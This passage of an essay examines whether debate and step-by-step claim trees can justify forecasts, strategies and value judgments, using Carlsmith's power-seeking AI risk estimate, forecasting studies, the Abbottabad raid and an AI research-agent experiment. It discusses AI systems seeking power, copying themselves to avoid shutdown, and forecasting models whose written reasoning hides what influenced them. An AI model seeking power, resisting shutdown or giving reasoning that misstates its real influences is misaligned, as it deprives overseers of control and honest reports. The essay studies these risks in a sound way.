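P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B if A is true. Each factor is a smaller forecast, so the result is a claim tree with a probability at every leaf.

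If an event requires six independent conditions, each with a probability of 0.9, its probability is 0.9⁶ = 0.53. If each condition has a probability of 0.8, the event's probability is 0.26. Suppose Alice defends the higher figure for every condition and Bob defends the lower one. Their forecasts for the event differ by a factor of two, but a debate between them would end with the judge deciding whether a single condition is 80% or 90% likely, which few judges could do. Debate is supposed to lead the judge to a flawed step in the argument, but here no single step is flawed enough for the judge to notice.

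Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, used a chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He wanted to estimate the chance that AI systems pursuing power against people's intentions will cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. His original figures were:

| Premise, assuming that all the premises above it are true | Probability |
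|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand their situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
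| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities Joe Carlsmith gave his premises yields about 5%. According to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of his report, he raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later. Small changes to the probabilities can move the result that far. Adding ten percentage points to each, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%, while subtracting ten from each gives 1.6%.

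Carlsmith's chain of premises helps people see what evidence would matter. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises as narrower claims, such as that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test a claim like that, but they can't test whether humanity would regain control after a disaster that has never happened.

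Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of a draft, and ten people who published theirs under their own names gave the following probabilities for a catastrophe of this kind by 2070:

| Reviewer | Probability |
|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% |
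| Eli Lifland | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% |
| Nate Soares | More than 77% |

The highest figure is almost four million times the lowest. Without those two, the highest is Kokotajlo's, which is about 160 times the lowest, Garfinkel's. If each of them had given all six premises the same probability, Kokotajlo would have needed about 93% per premise to reach his figure, and Garfinkel about 40%. So people who had all read the same long argument for the premises disagreed about them as well as about the conclusion.

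### How the shape of a chain biases the answer

Carlsmith warned that multiplying the probabilities of his six premises could make the estimate too low. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the product regardless of their content. The catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, so the product is a lower bound even if every probability is right.

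*The Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates the bias with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of about 1.6%. After Trump passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance at 74%, and he won the nomination.

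The essay's main criticism is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages and is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. The candidate's chance of passing any one stage, considered alone, is 50%. But a candidate who passes one stage is probably strong, so the chance of passing all six is about 27%. For a candidate who has passed four, the chance of passing the last two is about 81%.

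This makes the leaves hard to judge even when they look simple. Today the answer to "Will he pass the fifth stage?" is 50%, but the chain requires the answer given that he has already passed the first four. The judge has to imagine how much those four results would have changed their mind. In Carlsmith's chain, someone who doubts that power-seeking systems would do a trillion dollars of damage has to suppose that they did, and then estimate how well the people who let it happen would contain the next attempt.

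*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite bias, in which a forecaster can make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the chance of each. Ten ways with a true chance of 2% each give at most a 20% chance in total. A forecaster who puts each at 5% and adds them up gets 50%.

Soares and Lifland both objected to the direction of Carlsmith's chain, since one could instead list what has to go right for humanity to be safe. If catastrophe requires six things that each have a probability of 80%, its probability is 26%, but if safety requires six such things, the probability of catastrophe is 74%. A judge who checked either list one item at a time might find nothing to object to. Asking for both lists is an easy test, because a large gap between the answers shows that some of the individual probabilities are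 wrong, though not which ones.

### Where splitting an estimate helps

Psychologists have tested decomposition, or answering a question in parts, on quantities that people can look up, so it is easy to check whether it improved the answers. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly assigned 151 people to answer questions either directly or in parts. The results favoured answering in parts, especially for questions about which people knew little.

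*Judgmental decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) found that breaking an estimate into parts can improve or reduce its accuracy, depending on the quantity being estimated. MacGregor and Armstrong observed that by the early 1990s researchers regarded this method, called decomposition, as useful almost everywhere and hardly ever risky. In the paper's reanalysis of two earlier studies, decomposition improved accuracy for nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers but not for six others. In a new experiment with 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems, it again helped with extreme, uncertain quantities but often made other estimates worse.

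Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose people guessing a very large number are typically wrong by a factor of 100, but could guess each of four parts to within a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4. If all four errors go the same way, it is wrong by a factor of 16, still much better than 100. But somebody who could have guessed the whole to within 20% would lose accuracy by splitting it. MacGregor gave similar advice in a 2001 review, and warned that multiplying parts is especially sensitive to errors that go the same way.

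Forecasters can take some encouragement from these experiments when they have almost no idea of a probability, as with a rare disaster. But in the experiments, whoever broke the quantity into parts knew the formula was right. Total consumption, for example, must equal the number of households times the average amount each uses. Carlsmith's chain has no such guarantee, because the outcome might come about some other way, and nobody could have looked up any of its component probabilities.

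### Whether good reasons go with good forecasts

A decision-maker who can't check a forecast step by step might still recognise good reasoning when they read it. Researchers can test this with forecasts whose outcomes they know. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% averages 0.21 and a forecast of 90% averages 0.25, so exaggerating makes the average score worse.

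Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied 55,463 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, each with a written rationale (median length 35 words). A language model rated every rationale for sixty patterns, such as use of statistics, extreme confidence and reliance on gut feeling. The team combined the ratings into one number and compared it with how much better the forecast's Brier score was than that of the median recent forecast on the same question.

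For single forecasts, the correlation between the quality of the written reasons and accuracy was 0.19, so quality accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation is low partly because of luck, since events that even a perfect forecaster gives a 10% chance sometimes happen. It rose to 0.51 for averages over a whole season. Written reasons are therefore better evidence of a forecaster's skill than of any one forecast's accuracy. They were also much better for identifying weak forecasts than for picking out the best.

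Other forecasters rated 5,190 of the rationales using a checklist from their training, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecasts, against 0.23 for the model on the same rationales. The human raters favoured long rationales, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy, and they almost ignored extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign. The comparison is a little unfair because the human raters saw only the reasons, while the model also saw the forecast and could notice when the two didn't match. In a later study with different people and questions, human ratings did slightly better than the model's on single forecasts, at 0.19 against 0.16.

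None of this tests a step-by-step justification. One of the sixty patterns was breaking a question into parts and estimating each, but Karvetski and colleagues dropped it from the analysis because under 1% of rationales showed it. If forecasters had been made to write out a chain of conditions, their reasons might have been a better guide to accuracy, or might only have been longer and therefore more impressive to readers. The best predictor of a forecaster's accuracy over a season was their accuracy in the previous season, with a correlation of 0.70.

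### Eight weeks of argument

Nobody had to answer objections to those rationales. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects in which people argued about the same forecasts for much longer.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, estimated the chances of various global disasters. The organisers put them in teams and offered prizes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for experts to supply knowledge and superforecasters to supply skill at prediction, so that the two groups would converge on good estimates. They did not converge on most of the risks. The AI experts' final median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

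The Forecasting Research Institute then recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and had them work together for eight weeks in 2023. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) reports the outcome. All estimates below are medians.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
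| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their estimates. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, because each could summarise the other's case well. They searched for cruxes, questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI can do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Institute expected the answer to reduce the 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points.

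The groups still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points, as the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many species have died out since humans arrived.

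The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future. A debate can't resolve this disagreement by finding a weak step, because someone can accept every step and still expect the argument as a whole to be wrong. One reader of the Institute's summary agreed with the sceptics, reasoning that complicated arguments about the future usually fail, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records counts against it. Another thought the concerned group needed long arguments only because it was predicting a break with precedent.

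The collaboration was small, and the Institute chose people who already held strong views. An undecided judge might be easier to persuade. But the participants had far more time than any judge in a debate would have, and they were looking for a question whose answer would settle their disagreement. They found only questions whose answers would leave most of it unresolved.

### AI forecasters and their reasons

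AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, said its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing test. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs placed second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a writer who works with an AI forecasting company, calls the recent tournament placings "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

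The same writer argues that people often use judgment when a proper analysis would take too long, while an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on historical rates. For one question, an AI system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A judge could look up counts like these but would still have to accept the choice of which past cases to count, as with the two groups of bridges.

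Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example of such a justification. A system from the company FutureSearch forecast a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a low probability because someone would have to do four hard things: overcome more than 200 viruses, finish trials and win approval in time, persuade people to use the treatment, and measure the fall in infections. A judge could check many of the facts it cited, such as a 2025 trial in which ultraviolet air cleaning had no significant effect. But the system did not give a probability for any of the four requirements. If they are independent and each has a 51% probability, the forecast would be 7%. At 60% each, it would be 13%.

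Estimating those numbers would require conditional forecasts, since every leaf after the first assumes the ones before it. AI systems were noticeably worse at these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared. The researchers interviewed in that article expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. A system that matches human forecasters on ordinary questions may therefore not be able to supply the leaves of a chain like Carlsmith's.

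The gap between a model's stated reasons and what influenced its answer also appears in forecasting. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed news articles from the material given to a forecasting model. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect on the forecast, the written reasoning stayed the same. When the team added fabricated evidence, the reasoning failed to reveal its influence only 2.9% of the time. The team also made a larger model answer before reasoning and found that its answer and confidence were already mostly settled. A classifier trained on the smaller model's internal activity tracked changes in its forecasts much better than the written reasoning did. Both models are small by current standards, and the systems that win tournaments go through long research processes, so the figures may not apply to other systems.

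*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) explains that this is harder to catch in forecasting than in mathematics, where a reader can check whether each line follows from the last, because a forecast has no single correct line of reasoning to compare it with. In response, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) has another model mark the reasoning on five points, including how well the system uses its sources and whether the forecast fits the reasons. It found that human raters gave similar marks to 170 predictions. That agreement is reassuring, but the tournament rationales showed that people can also agree in liking the wrong things.

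Letting models argue has had mixed results. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three language models forecast 202 questions, read one another's reasons, and forecast again. When the three were different models with the same information, their log loss, a measure of forecast error, fell by about 4%. That is roughly the same as giving the right outcome a probability of 61.8% instead of 60.6%. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve. The improvement was statistically significant in only one of four conditions, and would not have been significant there after correcting for the four tests.

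*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, debate among models with identical inputs doesn't change their expected accuracy. It proposes giving each model different evidence. Schneider and Schramm tried something similar, but the extra information didn't improve forecasts even before the models communicated, so they could hardly test whether sharing it helps.

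Discussion can also make models less accurate. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), models judged how prediction-market questions had turned out. Independent votes, weighted by confidence, were right 83% of the time. When the models deliberated, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than that of any single model, because some models gave up correct answers in response to more confident ones. The questions were about events that had already happened, for which evidence should be easier to find than for forecasts. None of these experiments had a separate judge or a model assigned to attack the answer, so they don't show how a full debate about a forecast would go.

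### How long a track record has to be

If the steps don't justify a forecast, the supervisor can rely on the forecaster's record instead, but a record takes a long time to become informative. Suppose one forecaster gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and another gets 75% right, and each answers a different set of independent questions. The table gives the number of questions each must answer for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none.

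| True accuracy of the two forecasters | Resolved questions needed for each |
|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 32 |
| 80% and 70% | About 290 |
| 80% and 75% | About 1,100 |
| 80% and 79% | About 25,600 |

The geopolitical tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied closed 498 questions in four years. At that rate, 1,100 questions would take almost nine years. Fewer are needed if both forecasters answer the same questions, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If one forecaster is right and the other wrong on 15% of the questions, about 470 are enough.

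AI systems can build a forecasting record faster than people because they can answer every open question at once. Developers can also test them on old questions, using only the news available at the time, but this works only if the model doesn't know what happened next. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* reports that telling a model to ignore what it knows is no substitute, and that models trained to reason at length were the worst at it, even though their written reasoning showed no obvious sign of that knowledge. A thousand questions can also amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests if many of them depend on the same election or war.

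Forecasts on many other questions do not make up for a lack of questions similar to the one being judged. If AI has caused no catastrophe by 2100, that outcome would raise the odds that the sceptics had the better estimate by a factor of only 1.25, because they gave it a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group gave it 80%. Many of the cruxes will resolve in 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far people should then trust whichever group was more accurate on them about 2100.

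## Long-range strategy

Someone choosing a strategy has to decide what to do, while a forecaster only has to predict what will happen. The right choice depends on how others will respond and what the options will be after that. The same is true of games, which are the best case for the view that a judge needs to check only one path through a large argument.

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. If AlphaZero recommends a move, only a player of about the same strength can tell whether it is good. Irving and colleagues suggest asking another copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then asking the first copy to answer that, and so on until the game is over. Even a novice can judge this debate without knowing what made the move good, because the side with the higher score wins. One game doesn't prove that the first move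 was right, since the loser may have gone wrong later, but it is good evidence if both sides are strong.

### Five hundred moves without a reason

Computers have worked out perfect play for chess endgames with up to seven pieces by starting from every checkmate and finding the positions one move away, then two, and so on. In some of these endgames one side can force a win, but it takes more than 500 moves. Even grandmasters can't say what most of those moves achieve, and nobody knows a shorter reason for the result than the moves themselves.

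Each step is still easy to check. Suppose Alice says White can force checkmate in 500 moves. She names White's first move and claims that, whatever Black replies, White can then force mate in 499. If she is wrong, Bob can pick a reply for which her claim fails. They repeat this until checkmate or until Alice has no good move left, so the judge only has to know the rules of chess.

This is a problem for anyone who expects a good strategy to come with a good explanation. The debaters also have to be very accurate, because even rare mistakes add up over a long game. If only one move preserves the win at each turn and Alice finds it 99.9% of the time, she fails to demonstrate a true claim in about 39% of games. If the judge stops the game after 50 moves, the debate has achieved almost nothing, because the judge still has to decide whether White is winning, in a new position that they can't assess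 either.

### What the world lacks

Debates about real strategies always stop early. Suppose a town has to choose between repairing its bridges for the next thirty years and replacing them with a tunnel. Alice argues for the tunnel and Bob argues for repairs. They can't play out the two plans as they would a game, because the town lacks four things that a game provides:

- **Fixed rules.** The government might allow heavier lorries in ten years' time, or stop paying for repairs. Irving and colleagues' halving method also works for a very long simulation, but only if the simulation is deterministic. If chance plays a part, two honest debaters can disagree about the state of the town after fifteen years without either having made a mistake.
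- **A complete set of moves.** A chess player can go through every legal reply. Alice can answer every objection she has thought of and still miss the ferry company that takes half the tunnel's traffic.
- **An agreed final score.** The tunnel might cost more and make the town centre quieter. Nobody can add up those results until the residents decide how much quiet is worth.
- **A view of the option not taken.** Chess players can return to an earlier position and try the other move. If the tunnel costs twice as much as planned, the town still won't know what thirty years of repairs would have cost.

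Alice's claim tree will contain some facts, such as how much rust is on the girders, but her conclusion will rest mostly on claims like "traffic will grow by a third", "the tunnel will open within six years" and "a quieter centre is worth a higher tax". The first two are forecasts and the third is a value judgment. If the town held an exercise in which officials acted out the next thirty years, someone would still have to forecast the result of each move.

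According to *Subjective Probability and International Politics*, nearly all important assessments of uncertainty in foreign policy are inherently subjective, although analysts can still express them clearly as percentages. As with other forecasts, a judge can't check those percentages directly.

### The raid on Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011, American intelligence analysts thought Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and President Obama had to decide whether to act. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) examines the estimates his advisers gave him. At a meeting in March, the leader of the CIA team searching for bin Laden reportedly put the chance that he was there at 95%. Most people said about 80%, the senior CIA official Michael Morell said 60%, and a few went as low as 40% or 30%.

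A claim tree arguing for a raid would have leaves like the following. Friedman and Zeckhauser discuss the evidence and the timing, and any full argument would also need the last two rows.

| Leaf | Could a judge check it before the raid? |
|---|---|
| A man suspected of being bin Laden's former courier led operatives to the compound | Largely, from the operatives' records |
| He had said on the phone that he was "with the same people as before" | Yes, from a record of the call |
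| He meant al-Qaeda | No, this was a judgment about what he meant |
| The compound did not belong to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse | Only in part, because much of the evidence fitted these explanations too |
| Bin Laden was living there | No, and the estimates ran from 30% to 95% |
| Another month of watching would not settle the question | No, this was a forecast |
| Waiting would give him more chance to notice and flee | No, this was a forecast |
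| A team could get in and out, and the United States could live with Pakistan's reaction | Only in part, because a team can rehearse a raid but not another government's reaction |
| Finding him was worth the risk of raiding the wrong house | No, this was a value judgment |

The judge could have settled the first two leaves much as the official settled the thickness of the flanges. A debate about the third might not have changed the overall estimate much. Friedman and Zeckhauser suppose that the chance of finding bin Laden was about 80% if analysts had understood the phone call correctly and 40% if they hadn't. Someone who thought the analysts were twice as likely to be right as wrong should have put the overall chance at 67%, compared with 60% for someone who thought the two equally likely.

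Morell said that the advisers were all looking at the same evidence and that their estimates differed more because of past experience. He had worked on the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In an interview published as KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), Friedman said Morell told the president that he was deliberately lowering his estimate a little for this reason. The lowest estimate came from a group instructed to be sceptical, and some people thought the team leader had become too attached to his own conclusion. A debater could have pointed all this out, but it concerns how far to trust each adviser and doesn't identify a faulty step in the argument about the compound.

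Friedman and Zeckhauser think the analysts should have combined their estimates before presenting them, giving more weight to the more credible ones. The simple average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. In their account, Obama found the range of numbers confusing and concluded that the odds were about even, which suggests that he gave the lowest estimates too much weight. John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes this reading of Obama's remarks and describes him as having to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there.

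Whether the disagreement mattered depends on what was at stake. Let G be the benefit of a raid that finds bin Laden and L the harm done by a raid on the wrong house. Leaving out the option of waiting, and the chance that a raid fails even though he is there, a raid is worthwhile if the probability p that he is there satisfies

p > L / (G + L)

If the harm is a third as large as the benefit, p has to be above 25%, and every adviser's estimate supports a raid. If the harm and benefit are equal, p has to be above 50%, and the lowest estimates count against a raid. If the harm is three times the benefit, p has to be above 75%, and even Morell's estimate is too low.

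Obama ordered the raid. If he thought the odds were even, he must have considered the benefit of success at least as large as the harm of failure. With those values, he would still have ordered the raid at 60%, 80% or 95%, though perhaps not at 30% or 40%. His choice was therefore robust to most of the disagreement about where bin Laden was, but much less so to disagreement about how bad a failed raid would be, which was one of the premises that nobody could check.

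Deciding whether to wait requires another forecast. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to say how far their estimate might move if they had more time. Their invented examples all start with a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the house. In one, the estimate is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80% a month later. In another, there is a 35% chance that analysts will learn he is definitely there, a 15% chance that they will learn he isn't, and a 50% chance that the estimate will stay at 70%. If a raid is worthwhile above 50%, waiting is pointless in the first case because it can't change the decision. In the second, waiting has a 15% chance of preventing a raid on the wrong house.

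A judge can check whether the possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 70%. They have to, because an analyst who expects the estimate to rise should raise it now. This check can expose an inconsistent analyst, but both of these cases pass it, so the judge would still have to take the analyst's word for which one applied.

Bin Laden was in the compound. That outcome favours the 95% estimate over the 30% one by only about three to one, and it doesn't reveal what another month of watching would have shown.

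### Founders who had to state a theory

Researchers can run experiments on how small companies choose a strategy, though they can't repeat the 2011 decision with advisers who reason differently. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), by Arnaldo Camuffo and three colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 116 Italian startups. All the founders had ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether their idea was feasible. One group also learned to state a theory of why the idea would work, derive predictions from it, and test them. The rest followed their own intuitions about how to assess their ideas.

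*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) added three more trials, for a total of 759 firms. One founder in London, who sold consumer electronics, had a theory that customers don't understand technology and only want to solve a particular problem. He predicted that he would sell more if he advertised solutions instead of products. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as being for particular devices, and reported that they sold much better than the others.

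The table compares founders who learned this approach with founders who had the ordinary training. The third column shows how many percentage points more likely the founders who learned the approach were to abandon their project.

| Trial | Firms | Increase in abandoned projects | Extra revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 (the original) | 116 | 3.5 | €10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | 9.6 | €1,517 |
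| Turin, 2018 | 132 | 15.8 | €3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | 9.7 | €12,228 |
| All four | 759 | 9.8 | €6,999 |

In the combined sample, the evidence for an effect of training is stronger for abandoned projects (p = 0.001) than for revenue (p of about 0.03). Only the Turin trial found an effect on revenue that was significant at the 5% level by itself. The training also made founders 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one radical change of strategy and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. The original trial found that trained founders made more radical changes overall, but the later trials did not confirm this.

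Camuffo and colleagues suggest that a founder who has written down why an idea should succeed becomes more aware that it might not, and so demands better evidence before committing to it. They also think a theory helps founders decide which ideas to try first. The trials are good evidence that explicit reasons can help the person who has to choose. But in the experiment with strawberry jam, giving reasons moved students' judgments away from those of experts. One difference is that the students, unlike the founders, had no customers on whom to test their reasons.

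That difference also limits what the trials can show about debate. Both groups learned to use interviews, surveys and experiments, but only one learned to design them around a theory, so the benefit may have come largely from better tests. A founder can find out within weeks whether a new advertisement sells more memory cards, but a government considering a raid or a town considering a tunnel has no such test. The trials also had no judge, since founders used their reasons to make their own decisions. Nobody measured whether an outsider could have used those reasons to tell a good strategy from a bad one.

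It is also unclear how many of the extra abandoned projects should have been abandoned. Camuffo and colleagues treat abandoning a project as a good outcome because it frees people to do something better, but nobody can observe what those firms would have earned had they continued. The revenue figures depend heavily on a few firms, since many earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million. The Innovation Growth Lab, which helped fund the research, reports that in one trial the trained firms were no more likely to start earning revenue, although their average revenue was higher. The researchers followed firms for at most 16 months, and in London for only nine, so the trials cover early choices rather than long-range strategy.

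### Choosing what to research

Buhl and colleagues' safety case excludes advice about which research to pursue. Developers may soon want such advice from AI systems, particularly about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. The easiest to evaluate is work that tries to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test. Next is what Carlsmith calls normal science, where people can ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether a proof is correct. The hardest is conceptual research, where experiments and formal methods help little and people have to rely on "just thinking about it". He includes philosophy and speculation about the future in this group, and thinks people have a weaker record of reaching agreement and making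 clear progress there.

Whether work counts as conceptual research in this sense depends on how people can evaluate it, not on how much thought it takes to produce. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives the example of Einstein's theory of relativity, which took an enormous amount of conceptual work but wouldn't count because experiments could test its predictions.

Carlsmith is hopeful about automating the experimental part of alignment research. He would then use AI systems to test and improve methods for evaluating the rest, including debate. He doesn't know the limits of those methods, and finds it hard to see how they could let an average online worker judge new research in string theory. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine also begins with AI agents that write code, run experiments and design tests. Checking a finished experiment may be normal science, but someone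 also has to choose which experiments to run. Whether one deserves the team's next six months depends on what it will find, what else the team could do, and how much the answer would matter.

Even experts often disagree about the value of finished work. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again.

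Kirgis and colleagues therefore chose reviewers who already knew the questions well. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit, and additional computing power for experiments. An author from each original team then reviewed the agent's paper. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

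The agents completed all of the engineering, and their first hypotheses were similar to the original authors' early ideas. Their problem was deciding which ideas to pursue and for how long. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests gave disappointing results, and never fundamentally changed their approach again.

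The agents' own AI reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. But it listed the serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have reconsidered the project. A judge checking such a review one item at a time could confirm that every criticism was correct and still not know whether the project was worth continuing.

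This is early evidence from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, but developers have since released stronger models. Because both papers were bad, the experiment also can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or reject everything.

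A debate could easily have exposed some of the agents' mistakes. One agent tried six ways of using a model's internal activity to detect unfamiliar data. When they failed, it concluded that looking inside the model gave no advantage. Both the human expert and the agent's own reviewer objected that six failures don't show this, and a layperson could follow that objection. The objection shows that the agent gave up for a bad reason, but not that a seventh attempt would have succeeded or that the team should have spent its remaining days on one. The original researchers could draw on months of work on the same question when making that choice. A debater who says "keep going" is forecasting the results of experiments that nobody has run, and if the team stops, nobody will find out whether the debater was right.

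## Value judgments

Choosing between a tunnel and thirty years of bridge repairs depends partly on whether a quieter town centre is worth a higher tax. No record or measurement can settle that, but the judge may not need one. If the question is what the judge wants, the judge's own reaction is the authority, and a debater can't demand proof of it, just as nobody can demand proof that someone prefers Bali to Alaska. The bridge inspector could be wrong about the weld, but a preference makes no claim about an outside fact. Value judgments might therefore be the easiest leaves in a claim tree to check.

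In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell define human values roughly as whatever makes people choose one option over another, corrected by reflection. They don't trust people's first answers, because people have biases, lack knowledge and run out of time to think. They consider the right answer to be the one a person would give with unlimited time, all the relevant knowledge, and help in avoiding their biases. Debate is meant to bring the judge closer to that answer. Asking "Do you prefer A or B in light of this argument?" may therefore work better than asking only "Do you prefer A or B?"

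Irving and Askell thought debate could also reinforce a judge's biases. A judge who drops a bias once somebody points it out will reward honest debaters, but one who likes hearing the bias confirmed will reward debaters who confirm it. They guessed that debate would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail below it, and they didn't know which side of the threshold people are on. One test they proposed uses job applications, since an earlier experiment had found employers responded differently to identical CVs depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Researchers could see whether a debate removes that difference without having to know which applicant deserves the job.

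They also expected some disagreements to remain after any amount of reflection. In those cases, they wanted an AI system to find an action that is reasonable no matter who is right, or to do nothing while people keep deliberating.

### One kidney and two patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. One of their pairs was close to an even split:

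| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Hours able to work afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Suppose Alice argues for Patient A and Bob argues for Patient B. A claim tree for either side has to contain facts, claims about which facts matter, and a step that weighs them.

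| Part of the argument | Example | How a judge could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual leaf | A has waited five years | Look at the hospital's records |
| Factual leaf that is a forecast | B would gain twenty years | Check the survival figures, and trust a doctor about which ones apply |
| Value leaf | A longer wait counts in a patient's favour | Consult their own reaction |
| Weighing step | A's longer wait and dependent relative outweigh B's ten extra years | Consult their own reaction again, or use a rule if there is one |

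Two honest judges can agree on everything except the last row. Suppose both ignore work and weight, and both give one point for each year of life gained and six for a dependent relative, but they disagree on w, the number of points for each year of waiting. Patient A scores 10 + 6 + 5w and Patient B scores 20 + 3w, so A should get the kidney if w is more than 2. A judge who sets w at 1 would choose B, by 23 points to 21, while one who sets it at 3 would choose A, by 31 to 29.

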